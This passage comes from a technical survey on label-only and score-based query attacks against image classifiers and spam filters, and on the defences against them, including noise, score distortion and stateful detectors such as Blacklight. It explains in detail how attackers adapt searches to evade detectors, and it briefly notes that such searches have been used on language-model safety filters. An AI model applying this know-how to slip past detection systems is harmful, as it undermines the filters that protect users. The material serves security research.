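For a linear filter, flipping a sign either helps or hurts, regardless of the other signs. Once the attacker has a sign pattern that reaches the boundary, a single pass through the features therefore finds the best pattern. In a neural network, the effect of a flip depends on the other signs, so the search can stop at a pattern that can be improved only by flipping several signs at once.

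Flipping 150,528 signs one at a time would also take too long. Neighbouring pixels tend to need changes in the same direction, so RayS flips large blocks first, then repeatedly halves them. On an ImageNet network, with a limit of 0.05 on the ℓ∞ distance and 10,000 queries per image, RayS succeeded on 99.8 percent of images, with a median of 296 queries. Sign-OPT succeeded on 36.0 percent and HopSkipJump on 19.9 percent.

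Chen and Gu also attacked networks hardened by adversarial training, which means training on altered images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one such network still classified 54.0 percent of images correctly after RayS used up to 40,000 queries on each. Its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 50.6 percent, under PGD, a standard attack that has full access to the network and uses its gradients.

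On three newer variants of adversarial training, RayS did better than the attacks with full access. One of these networks classified 70.4 percent of images correctly under PGD and 54.8 percent under a stronger gradient attack, but only 44.5 percent under RayS. Chen and Gu suggest that gradient attacks follow a numerical measure of the network's error that can be a poor guide to how close an image is to changing class. An attacker who measures the distance to the boundary avoids this problem.

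*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) saves queries by comparing two new patterns without measuring either one's distance to the boundary exactly. The attacker tries both patterns at the same distance. If only one passes, it is the better pattern. If both pass, the attacker tries a shorter distance, and if neither passes, a longer one. In the running example, lowering both features by 3 passes, but lowering feature 1 by 3 and raising feature 2 by 3 does not, so two queries are enough to choose between the patterns. When the test distances are based on how boundary distances are usually distributed, a comparison takes four queries on average.

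### A better start and larger groups

RayS and ADBA both start by brightening every pixel, whatever the image or network. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct a better starting pattern from the image alone, without querying the network. They divide the image into small square blocks and split each into coarse and fine patterns of light and colour, as JPEG compression does. Then they add random noise, with more in the kinds of pattern that vary most from block to block, and keep only the sign of each resulting change.

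The idea is that networks are most sensitive to noise in the patterns that vary most in ordinary images. The evidence is mixed. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was above 0.9 for both colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, and the networks were much more sensitive to brightness than to colour. Still, the starting pattern worked well on ResNet-50, with a median distance to the boundary of 0.069, compared with at least 0.318 for random noise and for the starting patterns of RayS and ADBA.

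The second change by Liu and colleagues is to flip groups of whole runs of equal signs. The new starting pattern contains such runs, and cutting the image into halves and quarters splits them. A block may then contain both wrong and correct signs, and flipping the correct ones cancels the gain from flipping the wrong ones. Keeping runs whole leaves between 6,000 and 20,000 units in an ImageNet image, depending on the size of the blocks, instead of about 150,000 separate values. The attack chooses between groups by comparing them in pairs, much as ADBA does.

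The two changes work best together. With 500 queries on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the old search succeeded on 45.0 percent of images from the all-plus start and 37.0 percent from the new start. The new grouping raised the success rate from the new start to 50.5 percent. It made no difference from the all-plus start, because a pattern with only plus signs has no separate runs.

The next table compares the complete attack, DPAttack, with other attacks on ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. TtBA is a 2025 attack that, like HopSkipJump, estimates the normal. DPAttack appears twice, once with the block size that gave the best average results and once with a block size selected for each image using some of the attack's queries.

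| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Within 100 | Within 500 | Within 1,000 | Within 5,000 | Median queries (limit 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% | 149 |
| TtBA | 0% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% | 978 |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% | 263 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 102 |
| DPAttack, fixed block size | 51.5% | 62.0% | 90.0% | 95.5% | 100% | 49 |
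| DPAttack, chosen per image | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 39 |

The medians include only successful attacks, so HopSkipJump's median of 149 covers only the easiest fifth of the images. DPAttack's advantage is greatest when the attacker can make few queries. With 5,000 queries per image, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack all succeed every time.

On adversarially trained networks the differences are much smaller. Here each attack could use up to 1,000 queries per image.

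| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: average queries | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 4.5% | 140 | 10.5% | 112 |
| TtBA | 1.5% | 361 | 3.5% | 302 |
| RayS | 20.5% | 290 | 44.5% | 189 |
| ADBA | 20.0% | 211 | 45.0% | 143 |
| DPAttack, fixed block size | 22.5% | 234 | 50.5% | 143 |
| DPAttack, chosen per image | 21.0% | 205 | 48.5% | 191 |

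The version that chooses its own block size led RayS by half a point on CIFAR-10 and ADBA by 3.5 points on ImageNet. With 200 images, those leads amount to one image and seven images. It also used more queries than ADBA on ImageNet. The version with a fixed block size did better, but its block size was chosen with the results already known.

Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services, from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and the block size chosen per image, DPAttack succeeded on 75 to 100 percent of images, depending on the service, and took about 20 queries on average. ADBA succeeded on 33 to 83 percent. The attacks were untargeted, so a new label counted as a success even if it wouldn't help someone trying to get a forbidden image through.

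DPAttack's starting pattern isn't directed at any particular class, and Liu and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. RayS has the same limitation, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out. *GuidedRay* (2026) extends the search over sign patterns to targeted attacks.

### Why the exponential bound doesn't stop these attacks

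Nelson and colleagues proved that near-optimal evasion under the ℓ2 cost can take exponentially many queries, yet these attacks often succeed with a few hundred or a few thousand, partly because they don't establish that their results are near-optimal. Every image that evades detection gives an upper bound on the MAC, but the exponential number of queries is needed for the lower bound, which these attacks don't compute.

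In the worst case behind that theorem, where the flagged set is a ball around the target, a single binary search in any direction finds an optimal input. The attacker needs the remaining queries only to rule out a flat side closer to the target. HopSkipJump can easily miss such a side. On the round part of the boundary, the normal points straight away from the target, just as it would at the optimum, so the search does not move towards the flat side. It ends with an input that evades detection but is farther from the target than necessary.

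Cheng and colleagues prove that OPT approaches a stationary point, where turning the direction slightly no longer reduces the distance at any appreciable rate. That point may be a local minimum far above the MAC. They assume that the slope of g changes gradually, and their bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of features.

The proof for HopSkipJump also guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, and it covers an idealised version of the attack that uses the exact slope of the network's score. The proof assumes that the score is smooth and that its slope is never zero at the boundary. A separate theorem shows that the direction estimated from labels matches the slope's on average as the test moves shrink towards zero. ReLU networks don't fully meet these conditions because their boundaries have sharp bends.

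Chen and Gu's proof doesn't assume a smooth boundary, but it shows only that RayS, given enough queries, ends at a sign pattern that no single flip can improve. One theorem by Liu and colleagues concerns an attacker who guesses sign patterns at random until one roughly matches the network's gradient. The number of guesses it allows for grows exponentially with the number of features. Even for the small CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 features, it is about 15 trillion for a 50 percent chance of a weak match. Liu and colleagues' theorems in favour of the new grouping assume that the correct signs form coherent blocks. But their measurements show that among the 2 percent of values that matter most, these blocks shrink to about one value in some networks and two in others.

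The attacks do better than these guarantees because trained networks are far from the worst case. Brendel and colleagues observed that the boundary usually becomes flatter as the search approaches the original image, which makes a local estimate of its direction more useful. Even a crude estimate can be enough. Liu and colleagues cite earlier results in which an attacker who got only the most important 20 to 30 percent of the signs right succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to get about as close to the original as attacks with full access. But those attacks aren't guaranteed to find the true minimum either, so the comparison doesn't show how close any of them came to the MAC.

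The success rates for RayS, ADBA and DPAttack also measure an easier goal than near-optimal evasion, since any image within the distance limit counts. HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance on an ImageNet network was 0.007 after 20,000 queries. The MAC for a typical image in the test can't be higher than that, so a limit of 0.05 is at least seven times the MAC. The exponential bound for the ℓ∞ cost applies only to attackers who must get within a factor of two of the MAC, so it doesn't cover this task. Under the ℓ2 cost, the bound for a factor of seven is still about 10⁶⁷⁴ queries with 150,528 features. Attacks under that cost depend entirely on real boundaries being easier than the worst case and on the attacker not needing to prove that no better image exists.

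## Defences that make the search longer

Label-only attacks on neural networks succeed partly because trained networks are far easier to evade than the worst case. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, therefore asked how many queries an attacker needs against the classifiers that a particular learning algorithm produces. Their bounds suggest that some algorithms naturally produce classifiers that take more queries to attack, and that a defender can add randomness to increase the number further.

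### Attackers with a limited number of queries

The attacker in this theory has unlimited computing power and knows the learning task, the correct class of every input and the learning algorithm. Only the training data and any randomness in training stay secret. After at most q queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering every possible input by no more than a distance r. The damage is the share of altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker do at least half the damage possible with full knowledge of the classifier, for at least 99 percent of possible training sets.

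The main theorem depends on how predictable the classifier's error region is, which is the set of inputs it gets wrong. Suppose that no single rule does enough damage to more than a share s of the classifiers that training might produce. An attacker who may fail with probability κ then needs at least

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

queries. With q yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^q different sequences of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Each rule works against at most a share s of the classifiers, and together they have to cover a share of 1 − κ. If the best rule works against one classifier in a million and κ is 1 percent, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Because of the logarithm, the bound is large only when s is astronomically small.

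Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the class of the closest training point, can make the search longer. Głuch and Urbanke place two classes on parallel lines, scatter about m training points along each, and let the attacker move an input by a tenth of the distance between the lines. The classifier makes mistakes where one line happens to have a long gap between training points. Finding one gap doesn't help the attacker find others, so the attacker has to explore the whole length of the lines, which takes on the order of m queries. In this theorem, the attacker has to reach a share of the possible damage that depends on the distance between the lines, rather than one half. With a linear classifier on the same task, two binary searches would locate the boundary, however many training points there were.

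The other main example has D features and two classes that lie on concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier is a quadratic neural network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In earlier experiments with 500 features, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet moving inputs by about 0.18 was enough to make it misclassify half of them. The task is the same in every direction, so the attacker can't predict which way the errors lie. Głuch and Urbanke prove that finding this direction takes on the order of D queries, but only for a simplified error region, a single cap of a sphere pointing in a random direction. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. An ellipsoid has on the order of D² parameters, so they expect about D² queries to be enough.

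A further theorem relates the bound to the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier's error rate is δ and a fully informed attacker could raise it to η, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries, where C allows for some inputs being more error-prone than others. With C = 1, an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and an η of one half, the bound is only about 64 queries.

Głuch and Urbanke also describe a universal defence, which turns any accurate classifier into a randomised one with at most twice the error rate. It smooths the classifier's answers over random noise and divides the input space into random regions that the attacker doesn't know. If the classes are a distance t apart, the attacker needs on the order of t/(√D·r) queries, where D is the number of features and r is the farthest the attacker can move an input. The guarantee is weak unless r is tiny. For the two spheres with 500 features,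 ignoring the unknown constant, it reaches ten queries only if r is at most 0.0013, less than a hundredth of the 0.18 in the experiments.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that an attacker can evade a classifier while knowing almost nothing about its boundary, because the two attackers have different tasks. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker needs a rule that works across the whole distribution of inputs, while a spammer with one message needs one evasive input. In the two-line example, the spammer only has to explore the area within reach of that message's point, however long the lines are. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that attacking a given point is a separate question. They based their definition on attacks through substitute models, in which the attacker stops querying and then alters many inputs offline. A high query complexity therefore slows down attackers who want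 to evade a classifier in bulk, but need not slow down an attacker with a single target instance.

### Withholding scores

A defender who returns only the class, without scores, reveals less with each answer and does not make the classifier less accurate. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, report that Tramèr and colleagues' model extraction attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries without scores, but still worked on several types of model.

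Withholding scores used to slow evasion a great deal too, but label-only attacks now need about as few queries as score-based ones, at least on ordinary image networks. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, tested the Square attack, a strong score-based method that changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help. Against an undefended ResNet-50, with no colour value changed by more than 0.05, it always succeeded and took 74 queries on average. The label-only DPAttack needs a median of 39 to 49 queries on the same type of network with the same limit. The comparison is rough, because the test images differed and a few difficult images can raise an average well above the median. But it contradicts Dashtbani and colleagues' argument that defenders can concentrate on score-based attacks because label-only ones need thousands of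 queries.

The benefit of hiding scores is probably more lasting for spam filters with yes-or-no features, where adding one word seldom changes the class. Hiding scores also prevents legitimate users from seeing how confident the model is. Dashtbani and colleagues mention medical applications, in which people should act only on high-confidence predictions.

### Adding noise

If a service has to return scores, the defender can make them unreliable by adding random noise to the input, to values inside the network, or to the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Dashtbani and colleagues instead multiply all the raw scores by one random factor, drawn afresh for each query, which never changes which class comes first. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, a factor of 0.5 changes the 60 to 55, and a factor of 10 changes it to 98.

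They compared these defences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 10,000 queries per image. SignHunter is another score-based attack.

| Defence | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Square attack succeeds | SignHunter succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, weaker | 0.9 | 86% | 64% |
| Input noise, stronger | 2.1 | 75% | 52% |
| Noise inside the network | 0.2 | 78% | 58% |
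| Noise on the raw scores | 2.2 | 88% | 76% |
| Random scaling, factor 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 60% | 24% |
| Random scaling, factor 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 49% | 21% |

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the effect of input noise depends on how large it is compared with the random changes the attacker makes to the input. More noise protects better but lowers accuracy, so they fine-tune the network on noisy inputs to help it tolerate more noise.

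An attacker can counter noise in the scores by sending the same input several times and averaging the results. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a change to the input lowers the true score by 0.05. If the attacker queries each version once, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14, and the attacker correctly concludes that the change helped only 64 percent of the time. With k queries for each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.1 × √(2/k). For k = 32 it is 0.025, and the attacker is right about 98 percent of the time.

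An attack that takes 200 queries without noise would then take 6,400. If the detector flags every query and an account lasts seven violations, as in the estimate by Debenedetti and colleagues, the attacker needs 915 accounts instead of 29. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of repeats, but an attacker whose changes have twice the effect on the score needs only a quarter as many, which fits the ratio Qin and colleagues found.

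Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging with the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | 1 query per input | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, weaker | 57% | 83% | 97% | 84% |
| Input noise, stronger | 57% | 74% | 95% | 85% |
| Noise inside the network | 59% | 72% | 85% | 84% |
| Noise on the raw scores | 57% | 70% | 87% | 84% |
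| Random scaling, factor 0.5 to 10 | 40% | 55% | 62% | 74% |
| Random scaling, factor 0.5 to 1,000 | 36% | 43% | 76% | 73% |

The last two columns come from a separate run on fewer images. Success against input noise drops at 100 repeats, probably because so many repeats leave the attacker with few steps. In another test, without averaging, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased success against the widest random scaling only from 44.5 to 46.2 percent. Dashtbani and colleagues take this small increase as evidence of robustness, not just delay. The averaging results suggest otherwise, since the attack succeeded on 76 percent of images with 25 repeats per input.

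### Noise on the class itself

Input noise can also change the class that the detector returns, so it affects label-only attacks. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) tested one such attack, HopSkipJump, on handwritten digits. Its final median distance from the original image rose from 0.006 to 0.022 when 5 percent of the answers were random errors, because one wrong answer in a binary search can send the attacker to the wrong place. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority answer reduced the distance to 0.007 but roughly tripled the number of queries.

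Their own version of the attack estimates the noise during the search and makes extra queries only where needed. It stayed at 0.006 with 5 or 10 percent of answers wrong, and used about 35 percent more queries than the plain attack. The defender gains little in return for the wrong answers. By their formula, when each answer is wrong with probability ν, the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many queries to estimate the direction of the boundary equally well.

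| Share of wrong answers | Queries needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 times |
| 10% | 1.56 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

A spam filter that deliberately mishandled one message in twenty would therefore lengthen this part of the attack by less than a quarter. Input noise is a better choice than random errors, because it mostly changes answers near the boundary, where few legitimate messages lie. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested ready-made defences that use input noise and found they added almost no robustness. The adapted attack did as well against them as HopSkipJump did against the same networks undefended.

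### Distorting scores in a fixed way

Averaging removes noise but not a distortion that is the same every time. AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), a defence from 2022, applies such a distortion to the scores so that, over short stretches, they appear to improve when the attack is getting worse.

AAA relies on the attacker always following the scores in the direction that normally leads to success. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested it against attackers who don't. On 1,000 photographs that a RegNet network had classified correctly, switching from the ordinary Square attack to an adapted one cut the network's accuracy from 61.7 to 41.5 percent with the stronger version of AAA, and from 79.9 to 17.5 percent with a simpler version. Dashtbani and colleagues found the same weakness independently. Their adapted attack raised the success rate against AAA from 46 to 81 percent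 on a CIFAR-10 network, though successful attacks took almost 3,000 queries on average instead of 115.

Fu and colleagues propose a replacement whose scores jump between two branches. A better attack gets a better score on one branch and a worse score on the other, and the attacker can't tell which branch an answer comes from. Under the most damaging of four attacks on this defence, the RegNet network kept an accuracy of 66.3 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for the stronger input noise. But that attack was weak even without a defence, leaving the same network at 61.5 percent, while the ordinary Square attack left the undefended network at 3.1 percent. The defence therefore added less than five points against the most damaging attack, and a better attack might do much more damage.

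*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more deliberate way to distort the scores. The defence uses the network's parameters to find the direction that would help an attacker most, then adjusts the scores to point away from it as far as possible without changing the top class. This adds about 15 percent to the time for each answer and changes the scores more, on average, than the other defences tested. With up to 1,000 queries per image, the defence reduced the success rate of one version of the Square attack on CIFAR-10 images from 88 percent to 4 percent. A version that limits the largest change to any pixel value still succeeded on 31 percent.

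Javeri and colleagues also tested two attacks meant to adapt to defences, using a vision transformer (a newer type of image network). The better one succeeded on 30 percent of images against the new defence, 36 percent against random scaling and 41 percent against AAA. But the ordinary Square attack had succeeded on 34 percent of images against the new defence, more than either adaptive attack. One of the adaptive attacks averages repeated answers, which wastes queries when the answers are identical. The other is the attack that Dashtbani and colleagues designed to beat AAA. Neither targets the distortion that the new defence adds, so the defence remains largely untested against an attacker who knows how it works.

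These defences and random scaling all leave the predicted class unchanged. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both acknowledge that this gives no protection against label-only attacks. An attacker who suspects that the scores are false can ignore them and use only the labels.

### Choosing among several classifiers

A defender can also train several classifiers and pick one at random for each input. Vorobeychik and Li analysed this for two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The defender uses the less accurate one with probability p, and the attacker fits a single classifier to an unlimited number of answers. The attacker's best copy then differs from the defender's answers at a rate of

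Δ · min(p, 1 − p),

which is highest, at Δ/2, when the defender uses both equally often.

Two accurate classifiers can disagree on only a few inputs. If one is wrong on 3 percent of inputs and the other on 5 percent, they disagree on at most 8 percent. If the defender switches between them at random, using each equally often, the attacker's error rate is at most 4 percent, and the defender's own error rate rises from 3 to 4 percent. In tests on the Enron emails, Vorobeychik and Li gave each classifier half of the features. Random switching made the pair harder to copy, but this advantage shrank with more training data, as the two classifiers became more alike.

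Vorobeychik and Li also found that the defender should usually either use both classifiers equally often or use only the better one. Suppose the defender wants a high error rate for the attacker and a low one for itself, with a fixed weight on each. If p is the probability of using the worse classifier, both error rates change linearly as p goes from 0 to ½, so the best choice is at one end of that range. When the researchers added attacks to the model, equal use was always best against targeted attacks, and the better classifier alone was usually best against indiscriminate ones.

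These results measure how well an attacker can copy the pair, but an evader doesn't need a copy. If an altered message gets past only one of the two classifiers, the pair flags it half the time, and the chance that it passes ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. With ten queries per message, an attacker can therefore search for one that reliably passes both classifiers. The adversarial cost of such a message is at least as high as that of the best evasion of either classifier alone, so random switching can raise this cost as well as the number of queries. A spammer who is content for half the messages to arrive can avoid both increases by evading only one classifier.

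### Changing the classifier during the search

The search algorithms rely on the filter's earlier answers remaining true. A defender can break this assumption by retraining the filter or rotating between models. Near-optimal evasions are especially vulnerable to such changes because they lie close to the boundary. In the running example, the filter flags scores of 4x₁ + x₂ above 13, and the 10-query search ended at (1.78, 5), which scores 12.12. If the provider lowered the threshold to 12, the filter would flag this input, although the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) would rise only from 6 to 6.5.

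The attacker can allow for such changes by moving further from the boundary. Lowering feature 1 to 1 gives a score of 9, which passes with either threshold, but costs 8 instead of 6.44. Regular changes to the filter can therefore raise the attacker's cost even when the MAC hardly changes. The attacker also has less time to search, since each change may invalidate the bounds established so far.

How much an attacker has to relearn depends on how different the new classifier is. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on fresh data has gaps in new places, so knowing the old gaps doesn't help. Two linear filters trained on similar mail probably have similar weights, so a word that got spam past the old one will probably help against the new one. If the models alternate unpredictably, the attacker can treat the changing answers as noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues list changing classifiers among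 the sources of noise an attack has to handle.

### Raising the minimal adversarial cost

The defences so far mostly make a low-cost evasive input harder to find, but don't remove it. An attacker can still avoid the long search by finding the input with a substitute model or a lucky guess. Raising the MAC protects against these attackers too. It depends only on the classifier and the cost function, so even an attacker who has stolen the filter's weights can't evade the filter at a cost below the MAC.

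A defender can raise the MAC of a linear filter by lowering its highest ratio of weight to cost, which is 2 in the running example. Suppose the provider could retrain the filter to have weights of 3 and 1.5 and a threshold of 10.5. The target (5, 5) would still score 12 above the threshold, but both ratios would be 1.5, so the MAC would rise from 6 to 8.

Kumar and Mehta describe several early methods based on this idea. Ordinary regularisation, which Lowd and Meek used in their maximum entropy filter, penalises large weights during training. This spreads the weight more evenly over the features, but it isn't designed for any particular attack. Globerson and Roweis trained spam filters to perform as well as possible when an opponent deletes the features whose loss does the most damage. Others averaged several classifiers or reweighted the features.

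The usual defence for neural networks is adversarial training, which means training the network on altered inputs. Unlike distorting the scores, this also works against label-only attacks such as RayS and DPAttack, which succeeded far less often on networks trained this way. Qin and colleagues note that a defender can combine adversarial training with input noise.

Adversarial training has greater drawbacks than the other measures. Fu and colleagues note that it requires a lot of computation, lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and often generalises poorly to kinds of attack not used in training. The evidence that it works is also mostly empirical, so a network that resists the known attacks may have a lower MAC than they reveal. The training also raises the adversarial cost only under the measure the defender chose. A phishing detector trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may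 be no harder to evade by cropping the logo.

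## Defences that recognise a search from its queries

The defences in the previous section treat each query separately. A provider can also record queries and look for signs of a search. In the 10-query run, every input the attacker tested differed from the target in only one feature. With 100 features, each query in such a search shares at least 99 feature values with the target, so anyone who compared the queries could work out which message the spammer wants to send. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that this makes their attacker less covert.

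Searches on neural networks also produce series of similar queries. HopSkipJump tests batches of nearly identical images, and its binary searches halve the gap between queries at every step. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compared such attacks on ImageNet with ordinary use and found that the average distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two randomly chosen photographs.

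A stateful detector works alongside the classifier and looks for signs of a search. It raises an alarm when a query is too similar to earlier ones, whether or not the classifier flags that query.

### Watching each account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a detector for services that require an account. It stores each account's recent queries. For every new image, it finds the 50 most similar images in that account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the service bans the account.

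A slight rotation changes almost every pixel in an image, so a defence that compared images pixel by pixel would be easy to fool. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small network to convert each image into 256 numbers, so that altered versions of the same image get similar numbers and unrelated images get different ones.

They set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause an alarm if one account sent them all in random order. Using 50 neighbours is a compromise. With more neighbours, the threshold can be higher for the same rate of false alarms, but the detector can't raise an alarm until the account has sent that many queries.

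In tests, the Boundary Attack always succeeded, but it took an average of 14,720 queries, which caused 288 alarms. Another attack, NES, tests random points around the current image to work out which way to move. A label-only version of it took 325,200 queries and caused 6,377 alarms. An attacker who lost an account at each alarm would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one image.

Both results work out to one alarm every 51 queries, which is about as often as the rule allows. An attacker therefore needs roughly one account for every 50 queries, so the protection weakens as attacks use fewer queries.

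Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who altered their queries to look less alike. The most successful version of NES succeeded 76 percent of the time and caused 97 alarms. When the researchers compared queries by pixel distance instead of with the trained network, the same attack caused only 12 alarms.

An attacker with one account could instead wait for the service to delete old queries. If the service kept them for 100 hours, waiting that long after each of 97 alarms would take more than a year. A history that holds a fixed number of queries is weaker, because the attacker can fill it with unrelated images. Chen and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $1,500 per altered image at 2019 prices for a history of 10,000 queries, compared with $20 without the defence.

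### Comparing queries from all accounts

Banning accounts works only if new ones are hard to get. Li and colleagues assume that attackers can open as many as they need and divide one search among them. Their detector, Blacklight, therefore compares each query with those from every account. It rejects suspicious queries but leaves the account open, so a harmless user flagged by mistake loses only the answer to that query.

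Comparing a single ImageNet photograph with a million earlier ones pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on a six-core server. Blacklight avoids this by reducing each image to a short fingerprint:

1. Round the colour values, which run from 0 to 255, to steps of 50. This removes most small changes.
2. Put the values in a single row and slide a window along it, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.
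3. Compute a hash of each window, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same contents. The calculation includes a secret random value, so attackers can't predict the result.
4. Sort the hashes and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Raise an alarm if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and 3,053 windows. If one value changes enough to be rounded differently, it affects at most 20 windows, or less than 1 percent of them, so most of the fingerprint usually stays the same.

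The fingerprints of a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes, and searching them takes a few milliseconds. The provider deletes the fingerprints every day and picks a new secret value. With the threshold at 25 matches, fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary test images caused false alarms.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attacks and four image collections. It usually detected an attack within seven queries, though the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. Rejecting the suspicious queries kept every attack from succeeding within 100,000 queries. The detector by Chen and colleagues clears its history after each alarm, so it caught fewer than 2 percent of attack queries on CIFAR-10. Attackers who continued with new accounts succeeded against it 78 to 100 percent of the time. An attacker who stopped each time Blacklight rejected a query and resumed after its daily reset would need about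 three years to complete even the fastest attack.

Blacklight did worse against attackers who were willing to change their inputs more. When Li and colleagues raised the distance limit from 0.05 to 0.2, it detected only 40 percent of HopSkipJump and Boundary attacks. Lowering the threshold to 15 matches raised the detection rate for the Boundary Attack to 95 percent but did not change it for HopSkipJump, and the false alarm rate rose to 0.74 percent. A phisher who accepts visible changes to a page may therefore be harder to catch than the attackers in most of these tests.

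### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted six attacks to stateful detectors. They tested three detectors that reject queries: Blacklight, PIHA (a similar detector for images) and one for malware. For every combination of detector and dataset, at least one attack succeeded 99 percent of the time or more.

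The table shows their results for Blacklight, which had stopped the original versions of all six attacks. The last column gives the number of accounts the original attacks needed against Chen and colleagues' detector. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump, and SurFree searches for better directions at random. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA were targeted attacks, and the others were untargeted.

| Attack | Answers used | Blacklight, CIFAR-10: success (average queries) | Blacklight, ImageNet: success (average queries) | Accounts needed with bans, CIFAR-10 |
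|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 18 |
| Square | Scores | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 2 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 21 |
| QEBA | Labels | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 19 |
| SurFree | Labels | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 3 |
| Boundary | Labels | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 14 |

Blacklight failed because attackers could learn something useful from its rejections, contrary to the assumption behind its design. An attacker can tell whether a query was too similar to an earlier one by whether it is rejected or answered normally, and can therefore study the similarity rule through queries, just as they study the classifier.

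Chen and colleagues had considered this kind of leak in their own detector and thought it too slow to matter. They estimated that an attacker could learn only about 5.6 bits of information about the similarity rule for each account lost. Blacklight's approach of rejecting queries solved the problem of attackers with many accounts, but it also made the rule much easier to study, because the attacker loses only a query each time.

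Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries needed to evade Blacklight add less than a dollar to the cost of most attacks, and about $18 to the most expensive, at 2023 query prices. Making Blacklight's similarity threshold stricter didn't help much. Its false alarm rate rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent, and every attack still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. The best attack succeeded 95 percent of the time against Blacklight and PIHA running together.

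A provider could hide its alarms by answering suspicious queries with a random class. But Feng and colleagues point out that a random answer may let the unaltered target through when the attacker sends it again.

On a text classifier, which is closer to the spam example, Blacklight reduced the success rate of an attack that substitutes synonyms from 100 percent to zero. An adapted version of the attack brought the rate back up to 78 percent, but it changed 20 percent of the words on average, which might lose a spammer many sales. Attackers have also used query searches against the safety filters of language models.

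More recently, Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight against DPAttack, their label-only attack on neural networks. They allowed 100 queries per image and counted an attack as a failure if it caused a single alarm. Blacklight detected 95 to 100 percent of the rival attacks and 76.5 to 78 percent of the original DPAttack runs. It detected no runs of a version adapted to Blacklight, which succeeded on 41 to 43 percent of images. Blacklight relies on the assumption that queries close to one target must have similar fingerprints, and this assumption failed against the adapted version.

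The rival attacks apparently ran without adaptation, so the gap doesn't show that DPAttack's search method is inherently stealthier. But its speed does help. Against an undefended ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on 37 percent of images within 10 queries, and a rule that needs 50 earlier queries can't stop an attack that short.

### Why a stricter rule causes false alarms

A detector can catch attack queries that are further apart by counting less similar inputs as a match, but then more harmless queries will match too. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove a limit on how well any detector of this type can catch attacks while leaving harmless queries unflagged.

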